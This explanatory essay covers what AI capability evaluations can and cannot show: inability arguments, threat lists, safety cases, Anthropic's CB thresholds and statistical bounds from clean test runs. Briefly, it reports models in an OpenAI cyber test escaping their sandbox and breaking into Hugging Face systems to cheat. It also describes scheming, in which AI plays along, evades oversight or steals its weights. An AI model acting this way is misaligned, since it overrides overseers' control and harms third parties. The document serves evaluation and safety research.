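# What AI capability tests can cover when no complete list of capabilities exists

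## What it means for capability tests to cover a model

A capability test, or evaluation, gives an AI model a task and records how well the model does it. AI companies and government institutes run many of these tests before a new model's release, partly to find out whether it could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. When the model fails the dangerous tasks, the company can cite the failures as evidence that release is safe.

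How well a capability test supports a safety claim depends on coverage, meaning the relation between what the testers tried and the set of things the claim is about. Coverage is easy for a car inspector, who can check every part on a list. Nobody has such a list for a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text and will attempt almost anything a user types. Testers therefore examine some of what the model might do and use the results to draw conclusions about the rest.

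### Basic terms

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task whenever it "tried". A model counts as trying to add if addition is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't imply that it has a mind. One can test this by changing one of the numbers, which should change the answer, and by rephrasing the question, which should not. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 + 34. The model's answer of 57 is correct but is no evidence of arithmetic, since it would also answer 57 to 24 + 34.

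Under this definition, the model need only succeed under *some* set of background conditions, such as a particular wording of the request or particular software around the model. An expert on Ming vases can still spot forgeries even if she misses one in a dark room. A test score records performance on one occasion, and capability must be inferred from it, as Jo and Wilson (2025) stress in *Position*. Two models with the same share of right answers can even receive different ability estimates if the analyst gives more weight to the questions that best separate strong models from weak ones.

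*Elicitation* means drawing out a model's best performance through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. For example, if a model fails a programming problem, a tester might let it run its code, read the error message and try again.

A *threat model* describes a route to harm, including who causes it, by what method, against what target, and with what help from the AI. For example, a criminal gang might ask a model to find a flaw in a hospital's login page, then steal the patient records. Testing this on a real hospital would be unsafe, so testers use a *proxy task*, a safe exercise chosen so that a model that fails it could not carry out the real attack. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI system breaks into a laboratory's servers to steal the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of a more powerful system.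 The proxy task is to identify flaws in login checks from a list of relevant information.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches one for a model that anyone with a free online account can use. The objective is to keep the yearly chance of the system causing an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million. The evidence includes test results and outside experts' reports, and the argument has to connect that evidence to the objective.

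That sketch relies on an *inability argument*: the model is too weak to cause the harm, even with no safeguards in place. Hardly anyone would dispute this for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. For a stronger model, Clymer and colleagues set out an argument in several steps. A red team (people who play the attacker) works out strategies for causing harm and designs proxy tasks to match. It then fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on demonstrations of those tasks, and the model still fails. The developer must then argue that the fine-tuning would have brought out the ability, that the model will stay this weak for as long as it is in use, and that the red team is about as good as real attackers at thinking up strategies. Clymer and colleagues concede that the last claim could be hard to justify, because a red team is unlikely to think of everything. A developer can also argue indirectly,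 as *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) describes, by showing that the model lacks some skill the attack would need, such as strategic planning.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

It is easier to show that a model has a capability than that it lacks one, because of how capability is defined. A model can do something if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions, which a convincing demonstration can establish. Showing that it cannot would mean ruling out success under every set of conditions, and testers only ever try some of them. A claim that a model cannot do something is therefore only as strong as the effort testers made to get the model to do it (*What Lies Beyond Perception*, 2026).

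Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, distinguish lower and upper limits on capability. A successful test establishes a lower limit, which is a level the model has at least reached. They hold that no current test can establish an upper limit, a level the model cannot exceed, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of a model. Clymer and colleagues are more hopeful. They think that if a model fails even much easier versions of the dangerous task, the wide margin can make for a strong argument that it cannot do the task itself.

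Successes need some checking too. A model may have memorised the answers or got lucky, and success on a test set carries over only so far. Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a model that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions. It will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but its score may not carry over to real break-ins, which aren't drawn from the set.

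Luck also affects failures. If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, the chance that it fails all K independent attempts is (1 − p)^K. Setting that chance to 5% gives a p of roughly 3/K. So after 128 failures in 128 attempts, the success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this figure as its cut-off for treating a task as beyond a model. At that rate, an attacker who made a thousand attempts would get about 23 successes. The bound applies only to the prompt and tools that the testers used, and p may be higher with a better prompt.

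### Why nobody can write the full list

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) calls testing everything impossible for a general-purpose model. The first difficulty is deciding what to count. "Writing software", "writing Python" and "fixing an off-by-one error in a Python loop" can all describe the same piece of work, and none of them is the one correct size for an entry on a list of capabilities.

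Test results alone do not settle which capability a model has. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) draws on a puzzle about induction from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, in which the same observations fit several descriptions that imply different predictions about the next case. A model that passes a legal test may be good at legal reasoning, at answering legal questions when someone supplies the relevant text, or merely at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. All three descriptions fit every question on the test, but they imply different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that depends on current case law. More questions of the same kind as those on the test would not help to choose between them.

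Researchers have drawn up taxonomies of capabilities, such as the 91 subskills in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026). The paper acknowledges that one task may draw on several capabilities and that the same capability may appear in many tasks. Even if the 91 subskills were a complete list, there would be about 2.7 million ways to pick four of them, before accounting for the subject or the order of the steps. Testers can't ignore combinations that are missing from the training data, because a model may still be competent at them, as *Skill-Mix* (2023) notes.

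The list would also go out of date. Fine-tuning adds areas of competence, and because a model accepts any input, others can stay unknown until someone happens to type the right thing. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Players found that the right inputs could get the game to discuss any topic, which gave them indirect access to GPT-3. The biologist Stuart Kauffman made a similar point about a screwdriver in *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013): the number of its uses is indefinite, and no procedure can list them all. Its uses depend heavily on what else is available, and for an AI model that changes with every new tool and user.

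Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, compare tests of "general" ability to a museum in a *Sesame Street* storybook that promises to show everything in the whole wide world. Grover tours its rooms and comes to a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside. Evaluators of dangerous abilities also can't list everything they would need to test. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), unexpected capabilities often come to light only after a system is in use.

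### The form of a negative claim

A developer who wants to say that a model cannot do something dangerous therefore has to say what, how often, after how much trying and for how long. Written out, the claim has four slots:

*no ability in set S, above success rate r, under effort E, until time T.*

S is the set of tasks that the claim is about, and it tends to grow as people repeat the claim. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives an example from biology. Whether a model finds or misses errors that testers have planted in published laboratory protocols is not direct evidence of whether it could help someone rescue a failed experiment.

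The rate r is the level of success at which an ability starts to matter. Harding and Sharadin remark that for some harmful abilities, even one situation in which the model succeeds may be cause for concern. How low r should be depends largely on whether the attacker can tell a success from a failure. Someone trying to break into a server finds out at once which attempt worked, so they can use a model that is nearly always wrong.

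E includes everything the testers put into the search: attempts, computing, expert time, tools, and whether they could fine-tune the model or only send it messages. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the details needed to specify a test, including the exact version of the model, the tools it had, and any limit on queries or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

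T is included because models and the tools around them change after release. Clymer and colleagues describe a deployment window, which a developer could extend only after a fresh assessment. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes a buffer that allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and organises its work), plus some further training. Once the gains exceed the buffer, the developer must write a new safety case.

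Finding flaws in software is a good example because published figures exist. CyberSecEval 2 is a benchmark that includes buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write more data into a patch of memory than the patch can hold. In the first results, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited 5% of them. Project Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, and according to Barnett and Thiergart, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. E had changed, while S and the model had stayed the same. Anyone who had taken the 5% as a fact about GPT-4 Turbo alone would have underestimated it by a factor of up to twenty.

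A careful version of the original claim might be that this model exploits no more than one in ten of the buffer overflows in this benchmark, given these tools, five attempts at each and no fine-tuning. The claim would apply only until 1 June or until someone publishes better scaffolding, whichever comes first. It doesn't cover flaws in login checks, or buffer overflows in large programs unlike the ones in the benchmark. A developer who wants to make claims about those needs a further argument.

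Evaluators have four main substitutes for the missing list, which specify different parts of the formula. A threat list fixes S as the tasks that some described route to disaster would require. Sampling fixes S by a distribution, meaning a pool of tasks and a rule for drawing from it. A capability ceiling infers S from a model's general score by including the dangerous tasks that look too hard for a model with that score. A search budget fixes E as a stated amount of attempts, computing, expert time and access. If a substitute leaves part of the formula unspecified, anyone who acts on the result implicitly assumes a value for that part. For example, a company that releases a model for a year based on a threat list with no T has assumed that nobody will improve the tools during that year.

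## Testing against a list of threats

Testing against a list of threats is appealing because a developer doesn't need to know everything a model can do, only whether it creates a serious risk of harm. Most of what a language model might be able to do, such as writing a sonnet in Welsh, has no bearing on whether it could help cause a disaster.

Clymer and colleagues compare a dangerous AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. If the robber is an infant who can't walk yet, the diamond is safe even in an unguarded room. Stealing it requires walking, so nobody needs to study the infant's other abilities.

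Real disasters have steps like that too. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, describes making chemical and biological weapons as skilled, failure-prone work that often has many bottlenecks. An attacker has to get past all of them, so a tester can show that a model is too weak by finding one that it can't help with. If that is right, the endless list of capabilities becomes much less of a problem, because the safety argument still holds when a model gains new skills, unless one of them gets somebody past a bottleneck.

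### From a feared outcome to a test

Companies were already testing for dangerous capabilities before 2024, but they often didn't state the reasoning that led from the tests to a safety claim. Clymer and colleagues wrote that reasoning out. They start with an unacceptable outcome, identify a strategy that would cause it, and then choose a proxy task for that strategy. One of their outcomes is an AI system that acquires destructive power on its own. The strategy is to earn money online and keep replicating until it has large funds. The proxy task is to use a web browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs.

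Clymer and colleagues ask only that the red team be about as good as real attackers at thinking up strategies. To argue that it is, a developer has to work out who the attackers might be, what resources they would have and how badly they would want to cause a catastrophe. The model itself might also come up with a plan, which is a reason to test how well it plans. The list therefore only needs to include routes that someone would find and use while the model is in service.

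*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through this kind of argument in detail for cyberattacks. Its top-level claim is that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It divides attacks into conventional ones, which developers can list from past experience, and novel ones, which they can only watch for after release.

For conventional attacks, the developer writes threat models, which Goemans and colleagues call *risk models*. In the main example, a technical non-expert uses the AI to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as a power grid. The risk becomes a concern if the AI raises this person to the next tier of attacker, a "cybersecurity apprentice".

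The developer then turns the risk model into proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues choose capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of characters. One set tests whether the player can find flaws, and another tests whether the player can exploit them. To set the pass mark, the developer needs to know how non-experts and apprentices would score with only internet search. The best way to find out is to test people from both groups, although volunteers may not try as hard as criminals.

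Finally, the developer decides whether a person will work through the exercises while chatting with the model or the model will attempt them on its own as an agent (a program that takes actions as well as answering questions). Testing the model as an agent matters because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent that does better than the attacker would with a chatbot.

For each step, the template includes a claim that the step was adequate and ways it might not have been. For example, a company that wants to release a model has an incentive to choose tasks that the model does badly on. Goemans and colleagues suggest that outsiders check the choice of tasks.

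### When a failed test rules out a harm

For failed tests to rule out a harm, the list must include every route that matters. Each route must also contain a step that it can't do without, and nobody could manage that step without being able to pass the matching test. In symbols, let H be the harm happening with the model's help, R₁ to Rₙ the listed routes, sᵢ a step on route i, and pᵢ a pass on the proxy task for that step:

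*H ⇒ R₁ or R₂ or … or Rₙ* (the list is complete)

*Rᵢ ⇒ sᵢ ⇒ pᵢ* (the step and the proxy are both necessary)

If the model fails every pᵢ, then no route is open, and H can't happen.

Suppose the harm is a gang with no technical skills stealing a hospital's patient records, and a red team has found two routes the gang could take. The percentages, which are invented, give the chance that the gang could complete each step with the model's help.

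| Route | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the website | Find a flaw in the login page (60%) | Turn the flaw into a working attack (5%) | Copy the records without setting off an alarm (50%) |
| Through an employee | Learn who has access (90%) | Trick that person into giving up a password (40%) | Get past the second check on the account (2%) |

Setting the percentages aside, we can suppose that the model simply fails at turning a flaw into a working attack and at getting past the second check, but does well on the other four steps. Those two failures close both routes to the gang, so the tester could have skipped the other four tests.

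Now suppose a contractor has left an unprotected backup of the records online. The gang gets the records by asking the model to search for the backup, which takes neither of the abilities the model lacks. Both test results are still correct, but they didn't rule out the theft. A shortcut can also replace a single step of a known route. If the gang can buy a working attack from another criminal, it doesn't matter that the model can't write one. The model's inability to do a step blocks the attack only if the attacker can't do that step themselves, buy it or get round it.

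Real test results are less clear-cut than pass or fail. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) describe handling this with a *capability graph*, a diagram in which each point is a capability and the arrows show which capabilities depend on or influence others. Evaluators draw the graph, design tasks to measure the capabilities in it, and use the results to estimate the probability that the model can do each task. They then combine these estimates into a probability that the model has the dangerous capability. Balesni and colleagues note that most evaluators do some of this only implicitly and usually don't draw a graph.

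In the hospital example, if the steps are independent, the website route works with probability 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 1.5%, and the employee route with probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.02, or about 0.7%. The chance that at least one works is about 2.2%. But independence is doubtful, since a model that turns out to be better than expected at one step may well be better at the others. A safer calculation uses the fact that a route can't be more likely to work than its least likely step. This gives an upper limit of 5% + 2% = 7%, however the steps are related. In general,

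*P(H) ≤ (the sum, over all listed routes, of the probability of the weakest step) + u,*

where u is the probability that some unlisted route works. More careful tests of the six steps could bring the 7% down, but they would reveal nothing about u. Balesni and colleagues say that there is no agreed procedure for making sure that a list of threats is complete. They suggest bringing in varied experts and updating the graph as research comes in.

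They also want tests for every capability in the graph, unless failure on the existing tests is a good predictor of failure on the missing ones. The argument requires only one blocked step per route, but the extra tests are worth having in case a step that looked necessary turns out not to be.

Sometimes every route to harm requires the same capability. Balesni and colleagues examine *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. They argue that every harm from scheming requires the system to realise that someone with opposing goals has power over it, and to respond by playing along, evading oversight or changing that person's goals. A model that can't reason like this can't scheme, whether the plan is to sabotage research or to steal its own weights. They see an exception, because a malicious person could fine-tune a model to carry out a plan,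 such as planting flaws in important software, that it could never have thought of itself.

#### Why correlation is not enough

Evaluators can easily choose a proxy task that correlates with a dangerous ability but isn't necessary for it. Goemans and colleagues define a proxy task as one on which performance correlates with the ability, but their argument needs the stronger condition that failure on the task means the risk model is of no concern. For example, good spelling probably correlates with success as a lawyer, but some successful lawyers spell poorly.

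Some of Clymer and colleagues' illustrative examples have this weakness. A model that can't open a Mechanical Turk account might still make money by writing software. Another proxy task is to answer more than half of a set of questions about bioweapons correctly, but a model that gets 45% might know the answers a terrorist needs. The pass mark has to be low enough that a model scoring below it would be useless to the attacker.

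Faulty marking can also make a test misleading. One of Anthropic's biology tests measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening that synthesis companies use to catch dangerous orders. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded for seven out of ten pathogens, while Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model overall, succeeded for none. Anthropic thinks that Mythos Preview took a reasonable approach and that the automatic marking script wrongly penalised it, in which case it would be a mistake to read the zero as inability. Anthropic says it doesn't rely on this test to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

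### How close each attacker already is

Whether a missing ability blocks a route to harm depends on the attacker. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, explains this with ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular attacker. The ladder is what the attacker needs to get there, such as expertise, money, materials and access. Each attacker already has part of the ladder, and AI may supply some of the missing rungs.

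The same model can therefore be useless to one attacker and very useful to another. A novice who learns from a chatbot how uranium enrichment works still has no centrifuges and no uranium. A state with nuclear scientists and civilian reactors is missing much less, so help with technical know-how could matter a good deal. Biology is similar. CSIS describes a 2026 experiment in which researchers used AI models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made nearly 300 of the genomes, and 16 worked. This took fine-tuned models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening, none of which a novice would have.

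Goemans and colleagues recommend in their template that developers test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least sophisticated abilities. They reason that a model that can't help with these is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. But a model that supplies four of the five steps an unskilled attacker is missing will look harmless in such a test, even though one of those four may be all that a skilled group lacks. The template allows for attackers up to the level of nation states, so a developer could test a separate risk model for each level. CSIS recommends something similar, with tests that compare what novices, experts, organisations and states can do with and without the model.

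The amount of physical work in the route also matters. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But when 153 people tried multistage work in a real laboratory, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether they completed it.

Cyberattacks involve few physical steps that could stop an AI. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal cybersecurity test had escaped from their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. An inability argument for cyberattacks was plausible when Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024, but it would be very hard to make for models like these. Clymer and colleagues had expected inability arguments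 to become weak for very capable systems, because an AI that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets separate thresholds for two kinds of attacker using chemical or biological weapons. The lower threshold, CB-1, covers weapons that already exist. A model crosses this threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers novel weapons and much better-equipped attackers.

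Anthropic rewrote CB-2 in May 2026 to make it track the threat of concern more closely, according to the policy's changelog (Anthropic, 2026).

| | CB-2 before the change | CB-2 since 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | For example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities |
| Help from the model | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and using it | Takes the place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds, so that the team can go all the way from design to use |
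| Scale of harm | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |

The new version is closer to a threat list because it identifies the main obstacle to developing novel weapons, which Anthropic thinks is scarce expertise. A model crosses the threshold when it removes that obstacle. The policy also gives a baseline, which is what the team could do with only the best AI models of 2023.

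Anthropic calls the change a clarification and says its earlier arguments for why models fell short of CB-2 would still work, but this is not obvious from the wording. The harm no longer has to be as large, which makes the threshold easier to cross. But a model now has to replace a specialist, whereas significant help used to be enough, which makes it harder. A model that greatly sped up a team that already had its specialist might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

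The difference soon had some practical relevance. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for previous models. It added that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. That closely resembles the old definition, though whether the model would have met it depends on how destructive the weapons could be. In September Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 also fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

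The verdict on Mythos 5 mattered less because Anthropic added protections against both kinds of threat anyway. The forum post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* concludes that many real decisions happen before a model clearly crosses a threshold. It proposes warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2, based on how far a model has weakened particular bottlenecks. These levels would suit a threat list well, since the tests already concern separate steps and a developer would no longer have to reduce their results to a single yes or no.

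For CB-1, models pass the tests, so Anthropic relies on safeguards rather than on a claim that the models are too weak to help. Opus 4.8 scored 0.47 on a set of virology questions that include images, against an average of 0.22 for human experts. It also exceeded Anthropic's mark for notable capability on one of two long exercises in planning how to acquire, design and synthesise a virus. The safeguards include software that blocks dangerous requests and answers, and Anthropic applies them by default to new models at the public frontier.

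For CB-2, Anthropic still looks for abilities that models lack. In one test, run with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, a model gets a small set of measurements on RNA sequences and has to predict how well other sequences will work and design better ones. Dyno has given the same task to 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market in machine learning for biology. Anthropic describes the test as an early indicator, "necessary but insufficient", of the ability to design novel biological sequences. This is the right kind of claim for a proxy task, because failure would then be evidence that a model lacks the ability, though success would prove much less. But the thresholds Anthropic uses are the 75th percentile of the human participants and the best human score, and a model could miss both and still be good enough for an attacker.

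Anthropic says in the policy that it can't yet describe in advance, in highly specific detail, the evaluations that will show whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it asks for a strong argument instead. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes some of the premises explicit. It sets out the case on misaligned AI systems (those with goals their developers did not intend) as numbered claims, one of which is "Threat modeling is sufficient". Readers who think the list of threats is too short can dispute that claim directly.

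### Do public benchmarks test the listed dangers?

Even with a good list, someone has to write the tests. The Code of Practice for the European Union's AI Act names capabilities that could contribute to large-scale risks, and *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checks how well public benchmarks cover them. It uses five benchmarks chosen from those that five big developers report, plus Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of very difficult questions. The six contain 194,955 questions.

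Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions with the capabilities and propensities each one tests, out of the 13 capabilities and nine propensities (behavioural tendencies, such as making things up) in the Code. Prandi and colleagues then compared three AI models' labels with the experts' and used the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the whole collection. Its agreement with the experts on capabilities was 0.75, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

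| Capability in the EU's list | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Offensive cyber | 31 |
| Long-term planning | 851 |
| Handling images, sound and other media | 9,502 |

By contrast, more than 100,000 questions were labelled as testing a tendency to hallucinate, mostly because a wrong answer to a factual question counted as a hallucination. The count of 9,502 questions on images and other media is also misleading, since most of them only describe something visual in text. The labelling will contain some errors, but correcting them is very unlikely to raise the 17 questions on weapons of mass destruction to thorough coverage.

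The choice of benchmarks probably matters more. Most of the questions come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects that was not designed to detect self-replication. Prandi and colleagues deliberately left out benchmarks of coding accuracy. The six benchmarks also exclude tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, although the researchers' own survey shows that OpenAI and Anthropic report these tests. The audit is good evidence that a regulator can learn little about dangerous capabilities from high scores on popular exams, but weak evidence about what developers test before a release.

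Developers can reply that they run the important tests in private, and there are good reasons to. A model can't have memorised the answers to an unpublished test, and a public test of weapons knowledge might itself be dangerous. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 lists five automated biology tests, two of which use unpublished sequences. Prandi and colleagues know that companies also commission confidential evaluations from outside groups such as METR and Apollo Research. They argue that private testing does nothing to close the gap they describe, because it is not part of any standard system of public accountability.

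The number of questions is a poor measure of how well tests cover a list of threats. A single good test of a step that every route to an attack needs would be worth more than 10,000 questions about steps that an attacker can skip. Outsiders often can't see the tasks in private tests well enough to judge whether a model's failure on them would stop an attacker. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* had to work from public evidence. It found that most of Anthropic's case for placing the model below CB-2 depends on sessions in which experts and non-experts tried to get help from the model, which fell short on strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. A count of benchmark questions would leave out those sessions.

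## Sampling from a chosen set of tasks

A threat list leaves out whatever its writers failed to think of. Random sampling partly avoids this problem. Testers choose a large pool of tasks, such as everything users asked a chatbot last month, and try the model on tasks drawn from it at random, without first deciding which ones are dangerous. A request that brings out a dangerous ability is then as likely to be drawn as any other in the pool, even if no one had thought of it.

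The method also needs no theory of how the model works, just as a pollster with a random sample doesn't have to know why people vote as they do. If testers sample tasks at random, they can set an upper bound on how often a model does something dangerous, with a known risk of being wrong. That bound gives them a value for r, the success rate in a negative claim, which a threat list does not provide.

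### How much a clean run proves

Call a trial clean if the event that the testers are worried about, such as the model producing a working attack on a server, doesn't happen. A clean run limits p, the chance of the event on a task drawn at random from the pool, just as failed attempts at a single task limit the success rate on that task. Setting the chance of n clean independent trials, (1 − p)^n, to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

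*p ≈ 3/n.*

| Clean independent trials | Upper bound on the rate (95% confidence) | Events the bound allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 3 million | One in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | One in a billion | 1 |

The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is over repeated use. If twenty companies each had a model with a true rate of 1% and tested it on 300 random tasks, about one of them would get a clean run by luck. Testers also have to fix the pool and the number of trials in advance, since a company that kept drawing new samples would eventually get a clean one.

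*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that deployed language models process billions of queries a day. Even three million clean trials would therefore not rule out thousands of events daily. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that aims for a yearly chance of catastrophe below one in ten million. If the service handled a billion requests a year, the chance per request would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁶, and showing this by sampling alone would take about 3 × 10¹⁶ clean trials.

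Small tests can still be useful. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how well a clean run, one with no harmful answers, separates a model with a given rate of harmful answers from one with half that rate. On AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, a clean run is about 14 times as likely from a model with a rate of 0.5% as from one with a rate of 1%, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. For rates of 0.05% and 0.1%, it is only 1.3 times as likely. If testers can run at most 100,000 trials, a clean run can't double the odds in favour of the safer model when the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that for harms this rare, people should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

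### When test items resemble one another

In the bound, n is the number of independent trials, which in most tests is smaller than the number of questions. Benchmark writers often start with one question and write variations on it. If a model can't write a phishing email to a bank's customers, it probably can't write one to a building society's customers either, so the second question adds little information.

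The usual correction divides the number of items by a "design effect":

*effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),*

where m is the average number of items in a group of related ones and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. If ρ is 0, every item counts in full. If ρ is 1, each group counts as a single item. With groups of 25 and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 300 prompts are worth about 88 independent ones and the bound rises from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur warns that putting the effective sample into the bound like this is only an approximation, and recommends modelling the groups directly.

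Writing more questions for the same groups soon stops helping. However large the groups get, the effective sample can't exceed the number of groups divided by ρ. A test built from ten sources with a ρ of 0.1 never gives more information than 100 independent trials, even if it has a million questions. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) finds that the problems in an evaluation often come from only two to ten sources.

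Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped prompts with similar meanings in four sets of security tests. They found that treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At a factor of 5.6, a bound of one in a million would take about 17 million prompts instead of three million.

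Repeated attempts at the same prompt cause a similar problem. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an earlier language model. Anthropic took five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. This supports an estimate of between 0.33% and 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce such a response in five attempts. But users receive individual responses, and readers can't calculate the share of those that are harmful because the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640.

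### Earlier results on aircraft and cars

Engineers ran into the limits of failure-free test runs long before language models existed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. Even a requirement this strict leaves a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years with about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

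They asked what a tester could conclude in the best case, when the software has run for t₀ hours without failing. For someone who starts with no view about the failure rate, the chance of a further t hours without failure is

*t₀ / (t₀ + t).*

After software has run for 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000, but only about one chance in a million that it will run for another billion. To get an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the tester would first have to run it without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Prior confidence in the software helps less than one might hope. In one example, a tester who wants to expect a million hours without failure after a test of only 1,000 has to roughly expect that already before the test.

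An engineer can load a bridge with more weight than it will ever carry and infer that it is safe under normal traffic. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this rarely works for software, because software fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events and testers have no single kind of stress to increase. Fixing a fault may also introduce a new one, and the hours the software ran without failure before the fix may no longer count as evidence. Developers have the same difficulty when they retrain a language model after a bad test result.

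In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the equivalent calculation for self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same 3/n rule, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. If the cars do cause some deaths, estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

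AI testers can run thousands of copies of a chatbot at once, so three million short trials are expensive but possible. Trials that take a model many hours, or that need a person in a laboratory, are harder to accumulate, as miles of road testing are.

### Forecasting from near misses

Most tests record only whether the event happened. With a language model, testers can also estimate how likely it was to happen, which is closer to an engineer measuring the weight on a bridge. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, call this a prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that yields dangerous instructions once in 3,000 responses is a near miss, but it will nearly always look harmless if the tester takes only one response.

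Their method starts with 100 to 1,000 test prompts. They estimate the elicitation probability of each, keep the ten highest, and convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p). They then plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high, fit a straight line to the ten points, and extend it to predict the elicitation probability of the worst prompt in a much larger set.

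In the invented example below, a tester has tried 1,000 prompts. The value of −ln p for the worst prompt has halved with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, which appears as a straight line on the plot.

| Number of prompts | −ln p for the worst prompt | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | One in 9 million |
| 100 | 8 | One in 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2 | 14% |
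| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 37% |

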